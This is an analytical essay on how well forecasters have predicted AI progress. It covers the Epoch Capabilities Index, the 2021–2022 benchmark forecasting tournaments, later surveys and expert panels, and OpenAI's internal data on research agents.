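The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks so that people can compare models over a longer period than any single benchmark can cover. Epoch fits the S-curve formula to all the scores together to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness. Models don't all have to take the same tests. If an old model and a newer one took the same easy test, and the newer one and the latest took the same hard test, the fit can place all three on one scale.

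The index has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

According to Epoch AI, the highest score rose by about 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch later gave Astra a score of 167. Scores rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, so the pace had hardly changed.

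Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4 looks much less steady over the same period. From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, the index rose by 8.3 points and the Tier 4 score by 25. From GPT-5.4 Pro to Astra, the index rose by about 8.4 points and the Tier 4 score by 60. After the rough adjustment for faulty problems, the two Tier 4 rises are about 41 and 36 points, so much of the apparent acceleration may have come from the change of test set.

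Astra's index score was also close to what the earlier trend implied. Epoch fitted a straight line to the models that had set records up to June 2026. The line reached 165.3 on 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8 for the next record. Astra's gain on the index was ordinary, although ARC Prize described the model as a "noticeable step-function change". The comparison is slightly inexact because Epoch recalculates all scores when new results come in.

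The smooth rise of the index doesn't prove that capability grows smoothly. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval, so a ten-point gain may represent different amounts of improvement at different parts of the scale. The post also argues that people design benchmarks in response to existing models, so an apparent change of pace may be an artefact of measurement. That objection also applies to an apparently constant pace.

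A single number also hides differences in what systems are good at. Most people get nearly perfect scores on abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on difficult science questions like those in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. One index can't rank people above models on one test and below them on the other, so *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four measures of skill. The ECI is still better evidence about the overall pace of progress than any single benchmark, because a faulty answer key or a leak in one test affects it less.

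### When saturation is a surprise

A benchmark's saturation means a forecast was wrong only if someone had predicted that the benchmark would last longer. Traders on Manifold at one point gave a 50% chance that the best Tier 4 score at the end of 2025 would be between 10 and 20%, and a 2% chance that it would be above 90%. Astra's score in September 2026 doesn't contradict that forecast, which covered an earlier date.

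ARC Prize had a clearer expectation that turned out wrong. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its staff thought that a model might need many more actions than a person even when it solved a game. They tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize didn't say how confident it had been, so the size of the surprise is unknown.

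A steady trend can also repeatedly surprise people who watch one test at a time. In this invented example, the capability index rises by 14 points a year, and three tests differ only in difficulty. Scores on each test rise from 5% to 95% over 14 index points, which takes one year.

| Time | Index | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 157 | 50% | 0.3% | 0% |
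| 1 year | 164 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 18 months | 171 | 99.7% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 2 years | 178 | 100% | 95% | 5% |

Suppose AI improves at a constant rate. Each year, designers publish a test on which the best model scores 5%, and models saturate it within a year. Someone who expects each test to last five years will be wrong every time. Those errors would show that the person misunderstood how benchmarks work, but they would not be independent signs that AI was accelerating.

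The change of pace in 2024 is harder to dismiss. The best models without extended reasoning had been improving by about 6 points a year on the index. Extending that line to September 2026 gives about 145, which is 22 points below Astra, or more than three years of progress at that pace. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, using data from further back, also found that progress nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 to 15 points a year. A forecaster who missed this change would have been wrong about many benchmarks, mostly for the same reason.

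Even an accurate forecast of the index would leave a lot of uncertainty about particular abilities. In Epoch AI's data, versions of Claude Opus 4.1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored about 138.6 on the index, but 40%, 64% and 73% on OTIS Mock AIME.

A steady index also doesn't guarantee much warning of a dangerous ability if models' success at that ability climbs as steeply as Tier 4 scores did in 2026.

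## The forecasting tournaments of 2021 and 2022, scored

To show that people were wrong about benchmark scores, we need forecasts they made beforehand. In two forecasting tournaments in 2021 and 2022, people gave dated probabilities for results on MATH, MMLU and other tests, and enough time has passed to compare many of those forecasts with the actual results.

### Jacob Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, whose group had produced MATH, commissioned a contest in August 2021. It ran on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters compete for prize money. Entrants gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

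MATH consists of competition problems with free-form answers, unlike the multiple-choice MMLU. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a short video. The last test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and measures how often a system classifies them correctly after someone has altered them to fool it. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts for June 2022 with the results:

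| Benchmark | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Two of the four results, those for MATH and MMLU, fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges that should contain the result nine times in ten. Steinhardt was somewhat worried that resistance to deliberate manipulation, a safety property, had improved more slowly than expected while capabilities had improved faster. A shortfall of less than four points on one benchmark is weak support for that concern.

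When the forecasters made their predictions, the best MATH score was 6.9%. They expected it to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. AI systems instead achieved in about one year almost all the improvement that the forecasters had expected to take four. Steinhardt had thought their forecast was aggressive.

The record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on the day the forecasts resolved. By Steinhardt's later account, the best score before Minerva was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and the contest would have recorded slower progress on MATH than people expected. The forecasters would still have badly underestimated the following year's progress. Because a miss on one date can depend on when a result happens to be published, the size of the jump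 is better evidence than the date.

### Poor forecasters or surprising progress

The contest had weaknesses that might explain the miss. Each benchmark's $5,000 prize pool covered 60 to 70 participants and four dates, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution participants could enter on some questions. Forecasters of this kind usually work on geopolitics.

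Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026. Its members used software without the limit on how wide a forecast could be. They gave about a 75% chance that AI would still score lower in 2026 than Minerva did in 2022.

Eli Lifland, who was later at the AI Futures Project, had published his own contest forecasts. In a reply to Steinhardt, he called his MATH prediction "quite poor". He thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if the forecasting software had been less restrictive. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

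Another reader argued that the forecasters should have been less certain because researchers had tried so few models on MATH. The reader suggested checking how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks in the year after their release. The best score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly the same rise as on MATH. The reader admitted to having the benefit of hindsight, and one well-chosen example doesn't show that such rises were common. But forecasters could have used this method in 2021, and it would have given them a reason for wide intervals.

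Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, because he had expected slower progress than the forecasters did and thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress still. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But no researchers had registered forecasts that he could score.

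### The second year

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the next round, for which he had registered his own forecasts in July 2022. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. The crowd forecast on Metaculus was a little better than his.

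The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. In the summer of 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had worked out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. Part of their error therefore came from not knowing about, or not using, existing models' results.

He also checked the reasoning he had published with the forecast. Most of the improvements he had listed as possible did occur. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, and that the next record might come from a system with less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. Those oversights biased his forecast in opposite directions, so his nearly correct number doesn't prove that his model of progress was correct.

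*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, overstates the evidence when it cites this experiment to show that AI experts and superforecasters alike systematically underestimated progress between 2021 and 2023. The description fits the Hypermind forecasts for 2022, but the evidence about experts that year was anecdotal, and the one expert with a scored forecast for 2023 slightly overestimated performance on MATH. The experiment made Steinhardt more optimistic about experts. He had based his low opinion of them on hallway conversations, and he guessed that people do better when they have to write down probabilities and have a little money at stake.

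If he is right, accounts from surprised researchers may make expert forecasts look worse than they are. Someone who casually remarked that something was decades away might have given a different estimate in a written forecast.

### How the XPT worked

The XPT covered nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. Shortly before it began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters get feedback on their accuracy too slowly and short-run events that indicate long-run outcomes are hard to find.

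The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process meant to reward persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants, about half superforecasters and half experts, first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts.

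The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. They also offered bonuses for explanations that helped other people forecast better, and for predicting other participants' forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute calls intersubjective accuracy. The bonus for intersubjective accuracy gives people a reason to think carefully about a question that nobody can settle until 2100, but it rewards them for knowing what others believe, which could be wrong.

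The participants had more warning than the people who entered Steinhardt's contest in 2021. Minerva's result came out near the deadline for the first stage, and at least one participant later cited the contest's low forecasts for MATH as a warning not to underestimate future progress. Even so, in their first forecasts the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, less than five points above Minerva's recent score.

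Steinhardt thinks they failed to predict Minerva, perhaps partly because they ran out of time. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, but he notes that the experts may have heard about Minerva before submitting them. Reading about a new model a week before everyone else gives an expert an advantage, but that advantage is little evidence that the expert understands where AI is heading.

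### The scores for 38 questions

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. In the table below, QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages, and the last column shows the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

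| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

This supports Steinhardt's 2023 ranking of the XPT's AI experts above its superforecasters, which he made before the outcomes were known.

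Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

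The experts' lead on AI didn't give them a lead overall, and the climate questions show one place where they did worse. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further out:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
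| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts' forecast for carbon capture was sixty times too high, and the superforecasters' was thirty-two times too high. So these forecasters didn't generally underestimate technology.

The climate results also suggest that the experts may have done well on AI because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and in AI that happened to be right. The climate and AI experts were mostly different people, and two climate technologies aren't enough to establish such a tendency. But anyone who credits the AI experts with special insight has to consider this explanation.

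### What a simple rule would have predicted

Researchers test whether forecasters add anything by comparing their forecasts with rules that need no judgement. A no-change rule predicts that a quantity will stay the same, and trend extrapolation predicts that it will keep changing at its recent rate. In the XPT, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

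Those results combine all the subjects. The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, such as attacks, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule is nearly unbeatable on questions like these. The results therefore don't show that either rule would have done well on AI questions.

In 2021 there were hardly any earlier MATH scores from which to measure a trend. The no-change rule would have given 6.9% for June 2022, even further from the actual 50.3% than the Hypermind forecast of 12.7%. A year later there was a rough trend, a rise of about 43 points. Extending it for another year would have given 94%, while the no-change rule would have given 50%. The best score was 69.6%, and Steinhardt's forecast and the Metaculus crowd's were both closer to it than either rule.

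Extrapolation works better on a measure that pools many tests, such as Epoch's capabilities index, but a trend line drawn in early 2024 would still have missed that year's change of pace. Trend extrapolation can't rule out surprises, but it is a good baseline because a forecaster who departs from it should be able to give a reason.

### How far the AI results favour the experts

Each ratio in the XPT table is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under the experts' view divided by its probability under the superforecasters' view. Multiplying the odds a person gave the experts' view against the superforecasters' before seeing the result by this ratio gives their odds afterward. Someone who thought the two views of AI progress equally likely to be right would start at 1 to 1 and move to 2.3 to 1 after the MATH result, a probability of about 70% for the experts' view.

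If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

Odds of 65 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 98%. On this calculation, four questions come close to settling the matter.

Independence is a very strong assumption here. It means that someone who held the superforecasters' view, and then saw AI do unexpectedly well on MATH, would have no reason to raise their forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad. Multiplying each group's probabilities also gives the superforecasters about a 1 in 32,000 chance of seeing all four results, and the experts about 1 in 500, which would make both groups implausibly unlucky.

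Suppose that all four results depended on whether language models would improve quickly, and that quick improvement would produce all of them. Say the superforecasters gave quick improvement a 7.5% chance and the experts 21%, the geometric means of their four probabilities. Once one result has shown that models are improving quickly, the other three add no evidence. The four results then count as a single question with a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, which moves an even prior to about 74%. The experts' record also becomes unremarkable, since events with a chance of about one in five are common.

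The second calculation is much closer to the truth, because MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all consist of written questions, and a better language model tends to score higher on all three. In June 2023 GPT-4 held the MMLU record, and a version of GPT-4 with further training held the MATH record. Ruan and colleagues also found that benchmark scores mostly rise and fall together.

The Olympiad result is the most independent of the four. The Olympiad requires complete proofs, and the result came after developers had begun training models to reason at length, which added something new to the methods that had improved the earlier scores. The four results may therefore provide somewhat more information than a single question would. If they provided as much as two independent questions, the ratio would be about 8 and the probability 89%.

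Other considerations lower the figure. A likelihood ratio should compare the probabilities of the outcome that occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the probability of "the achieved outcomes", but not the range of scores this covers. If it covers every score at least as high as the one achieved, the ratios for the three benchmarks are probably too large. With bell curves of equal width, they would fall from 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 to about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4.

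The number of experts may also have been very small. On the XPT's question about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the Forecasting Research Institute reports answers from about 30 superforecasters but only five AI experts, so the experts' median was one person's answer. When the institute included experts from other fields, the group grew to 12 to 15 people and the median for 2030 fell from 9% to 3%. If similarly few experts answered the benchmark questions, replacing one or two of them could have changed the ratios considerably.

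The four outcomes were also the ones the institute chose to highlight. The 38 questions included other indicators of AI progress, and adding them could widen or narrow the experts' lead.

The experts' view of AI progress seems roughly three times as likely as the superforecasters' to be the better one. That is enough to matter to someone who had trusted the superforecasters' timelines, but it leaves about a one in four chance that the superforecasters had the better view and were unlucky over a single period.

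The calculation also compares only two groups, and both underestimated AI. If a third forecaster had given each of the four outcomes a 60% chance, the results would favour that forecaster over the experts by a factor of about 2.8 per question, the same factor by which they favour the experts over the superforecasters. Such a forecaster is easy to invent afterwards, so a real test would require finding people who wrote those numbers down in 2022.

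The experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought the event unlikely.

### From progress to extinction

After Steinhardt published the 2022 results, one reader wrote that the post had made them feel "more doomy about AI risk" than any other that year, and added, "Perhaps for no particularly good reason." The post showed that capable people had given a tiny chance to an AI development that then happened, and the reader found that disturbing in itself.

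The ratio of 2.8 compares what the two XPT groups expected AI to achieve on three benchmarks and at the Olympiad, so it can't be applied directly to their extinction forecasts, even though the experts were closer on AI progress and had also given the higher median for extinction. A ratio for extinction would compare the probability of an Olympiad gold medal if AI is likely to kill everyone with its probability if AI isn't. Two people who expect equally fast progress would give the medal the same probability, even if one thinks advanced AI will be easy to control and the other thinks it will be fatal.

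Suppose an observer starts with a 50% chance that progress will be fast rather than slow and, independently, a 50% chance that advanced AI will be dangerous rather than manageable. The XPT results raise the chance of fast progress to 74% but leave the chance of danger at 50%, because the results were equally likely under fast progress whether advanced AI was dangerous or manageable.

The observer's total estimate of catastrophe can still rise, because advanced AI is now more likely to arrive within any given period. Suppose it has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. The overall chance of arrival then rises from 40% to about 50%. If the risk of catastrophe given arrival is 10%, the chance of catastrophe from AI that arrives by that date rises from 4% to 5%. This increase is much smaller than the difference between the two groups' extinction forecasts.

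A larger increase would require reason to think that people who are right about AI progress also tend to be right about its dangers. The XPT offers little support for that. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, so most of the disagreement over risk must have come from beliefs that the near-term questions didn't test. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought extinction was.

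## Forecasts made since 2024 and their errors in both directions

Unlike participants in the earlier tournaments, people who forecast AI progress after 2024 had seen GPT-4 and the jump in MATH scores, and for most benchmarks they had at least a short history of results to extrapolate. If they still underestimated progress, that would suggest a bias that experience doesn't correct.

### The AI Digest survey

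Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, an online publication about AI, asked its readers to predict several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, reports that there were 421 respondents. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Few groups would have been more inclined to expect fast progress. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

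Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The last column of the table covers the minority of respondents who also gave an 80% interval.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
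|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

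The accurate median forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it combined an underestimate with an overestimate. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The faulty problems that Epoch AI later corrected may also have lowered the result. The RE-Bench result might be too low as well, because it came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models hadn't been tested on it.

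The Cybench result was 20 points above the median forecast. From the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI thinks some failed to extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny that would follow. The second group misjudged what companies would publish, which is a different mistake from misjudging what models could do.

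Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some forecast scores close to the maximum, arguing that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve. Epoch AI found such arguments reasonable and was slightly puzzled that scores had stopped near 81%. It doubted that faulty questions were the cause, though OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in the benchmark.

The intervals test more directly whether these people should have been less certain. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the intended share. In Steinhardt's contest, two of the first four results had fallen outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Five results are too few to establish that a group is well calibrated, however many people forecast them, because one surprising score makes dozens of intervals miss together. Still, this group's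 benchmark forecasts for 2025 gave it no reason to be less certain about benchmarks.

The survey's revenue forecasts were much worse. It gave respondents an outdated starting figure, since the OpenAI part dated from August 2024, but that explains only some of the error. Combined annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, while revenue grew nearly fivefold. The same respondents expected public concern about technology to rise about fivefold, but it rose by roughly half.

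Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but their forecasts were slightly less accurate, by a margin that chance could easily explain. The survey therefore gives little reason to prefer short timelines to long ones. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect AI to take decades to replace human workers, if they think benchmarks measure only a small part of what workers do. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland's timelines and Ege Erdil's.

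### Expert panels on coding, task length and virology

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports their forecasts from late 2025 for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

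The score probably exaggerates the size of that error. The benchmark's problems change over time, and the set contained only 15, according to a comment beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's post. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would solve five or more of 15 about one time in six. The question also asks for the best score by any model, so luck can raise the answer but not lower it. The 14% forecast was too low, but 15 problems are too few to show that AI advanced by five years in a few weeks.

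The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the best model in April 2026 had an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3.1 hours. That was 0.3 hours below the median expert's forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

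These measurements are very uncertain for the strongest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. So the LEAP medians look too low, but it is hard to say by how much. The superforecasters were also less cautious than in the XPT. They expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years before the median expert did.

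Biology may be a more serious case. The AI Digest respondents put a 30% chance on OpenAI raising its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. This is weak evidence of a forecasting error, because a single event at 30% isn't very surprising and OpenAI sets its own ratings. But many respondents had doubted that a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training to create such a threat, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 could do so.

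The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in a separate 2025 study. AI matched virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments sooner than biology experts and superforecasters expected. Expertise in biology evidently wasn't enough to predict how quickly AI would acquire it. This error is more directly relevant to catastrophic risk than one about mathematics scores, because the ability could help someone make a dangerous virus. But answering questions about failed experiments is only part of that work, and the test doesn't measure how much a novice with a chatbot would achieve in a laboratory.

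### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Experts and developers overestimated how much AI would help with programming in a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Experienced software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. The developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time, but it slowed the developers down.

Poor use of the tools doesn't obviously explain the result. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk by METR's Joel Becker, he watched extensive screen recordings and saw generally reasonable prompting, sometimes better than his own. Many of the developers had used language models before, though fewer knew the code editor, Cursor. The trial tested experienced people on one kind of work, so it can't show that AI slowed programmers in general.

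METR's later research estimated that AI made developers 4% to 20% faster. METR thought this estimate was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to join an experiment that would sometimes forbid it. The experts may therefore have been right about the direction of the effect and wrong about the date. Their forecast was still an unusually clear overprediction, because METR measured the work instead of asking people for their impressions.

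*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is harder to evaluate because it makes many predictions at once. *tdko's shortform* (tdko, 2025), a forum comment, points out that the scenario predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the actual best was about 75%. By the end of that year it had reached only 80.9%.

In November 2025, after Daniel Kokotajlo gave later dates for AGI, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus treated the AI 2027 scenario as refuted. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he also stated flatly that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

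In August 2026, sixteen months after the scenario's publication, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, which put them about two to five months behind. The group's worst error was overestimating public attention to AI, as the AI Digest respondents had also done. The government takeover of Chinese AI projects that the scenario described for mid-2026 hadn't happened either. The pace estimate depends on which measures the group included, and the group had dropped its older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores.

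By November, the same forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, were saying that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario if METR's findings at Anthropic were right (quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*). In August that speed-up had been far behind the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. A measure that can move this much in one quarter is a poor way to judge whether the scenario was too fast.

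The Metaculus community's date for "weakly general AI" also moved later between 2025 and 2026. The crowd came to see its earlier forecast as too early, but the question is still open, so the change doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. The same applies to the later dates Kokotajlo gave in 2025 and has since abandoned.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the best evidence that benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is in practice. In it, the company announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at the jobs researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but on jobs that would take a person four to eight hours,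 more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention.

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compared these results with the benchmark trend. The agents succeeded without help on only 86% of jobs that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimated their 80% horizon at about 15 minutes, with little sign of growth by July. Extrapolating METR's benchmark gave about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. *AI 2027* had implied about 11 hours by July. Naam added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

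OpenAI published new figures in November. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimates how often agents finished a job on their own:

| Time the job would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* used this longer series to estimate the 80% horizon. The estimate was about 16 minutes in OpenAI's work, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes in Google's. Naam calculated that benchmark projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

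Much of this gap may come from how people measure task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, and as Naam acknowledges, someone who specialises in the work could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist who is ten times faster, the gap shrinks from 33-fold to about threefold. The tasks also differ in other ways, so neither number is exact.

A gap of this kind can represent a fairly short delay. Naam uses a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that the time horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's capabilities index, which has been rising by about 14 points a year. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, though OpenAI's models score higher on that version. Either figure implies about three doublings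 a year, so a 33-fold gap, which is five doublings, represents about 20 months, and a threefold gap represents about seven months.

That conversion works only if performance on real tasks is improving as fast as performance on benchmarks, and Naam says it isn't. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This is the more important part of his case, because a growing delay would make the forecasts less useful every month instead of leaving them wrong by a fixed amount, as a constant delay would.

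OpenAI's table looks different at lower success rates. In March the agents finished 23% of the two-to-four-hour jobs, and in October they finished 35% of jobs twice as long. The length of job they could finish about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. The benchmark trend implies slightly less than two doublings, which these figures neither confirm nor rule out. Agents may have started to manage long jobs some of the time while remaining unreliable at short ones. Naam's measure is the better guide for a company that wants to leave AI to work alone for weeks, because that requires reliability. The lower success rates are at least as informative for judging whether AI is gaining new abilities.

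Both readings depend on which tasks researchers gave the agents. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they learned to send 80% of their requests to monitoring, it would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers might also respond to a better model by giving it harder work, which would hide progress. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved.

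### Clear scores and messy work

Many of the underpredictions concern tests with clear scoring, while many of the overpredictions concern work that is harder to mark. This is to be expected because developers can train a model by reinforcement learning when a program can check its answers, and such answers also make convenient benchmarks. So the abilities that researchers measure most are often the ones that improve fastest. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) describe the gains from reasoning models as striking where answers are easy to verify, and warn that developers sometimes optimise for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use. Lee observes that in a workplace, goals may change halfway through a project and people may disagree about whether the work was done well.

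But the division doesn't always hold. The AI Digest respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which has clear scoring, and underestimated revenue, which depends on customers, competitors and prices, by almost half. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives a breakdown from OpenAI that doesn't fit well either, with success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure, although software is usually easier to check than a report or a message. A message may count as a success if it reads well, while infrastructure code has to work with everything around it.

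People's willingness to pay for tools that often fail may help explain the revenue result. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September, although the agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs without help. A tool that fails half the time can still save a lot of effort if the user can spot the failures quickly. Revenue can therefore grow faster than forecasters expect while AI remains much worse than they expect at working unsupervised.

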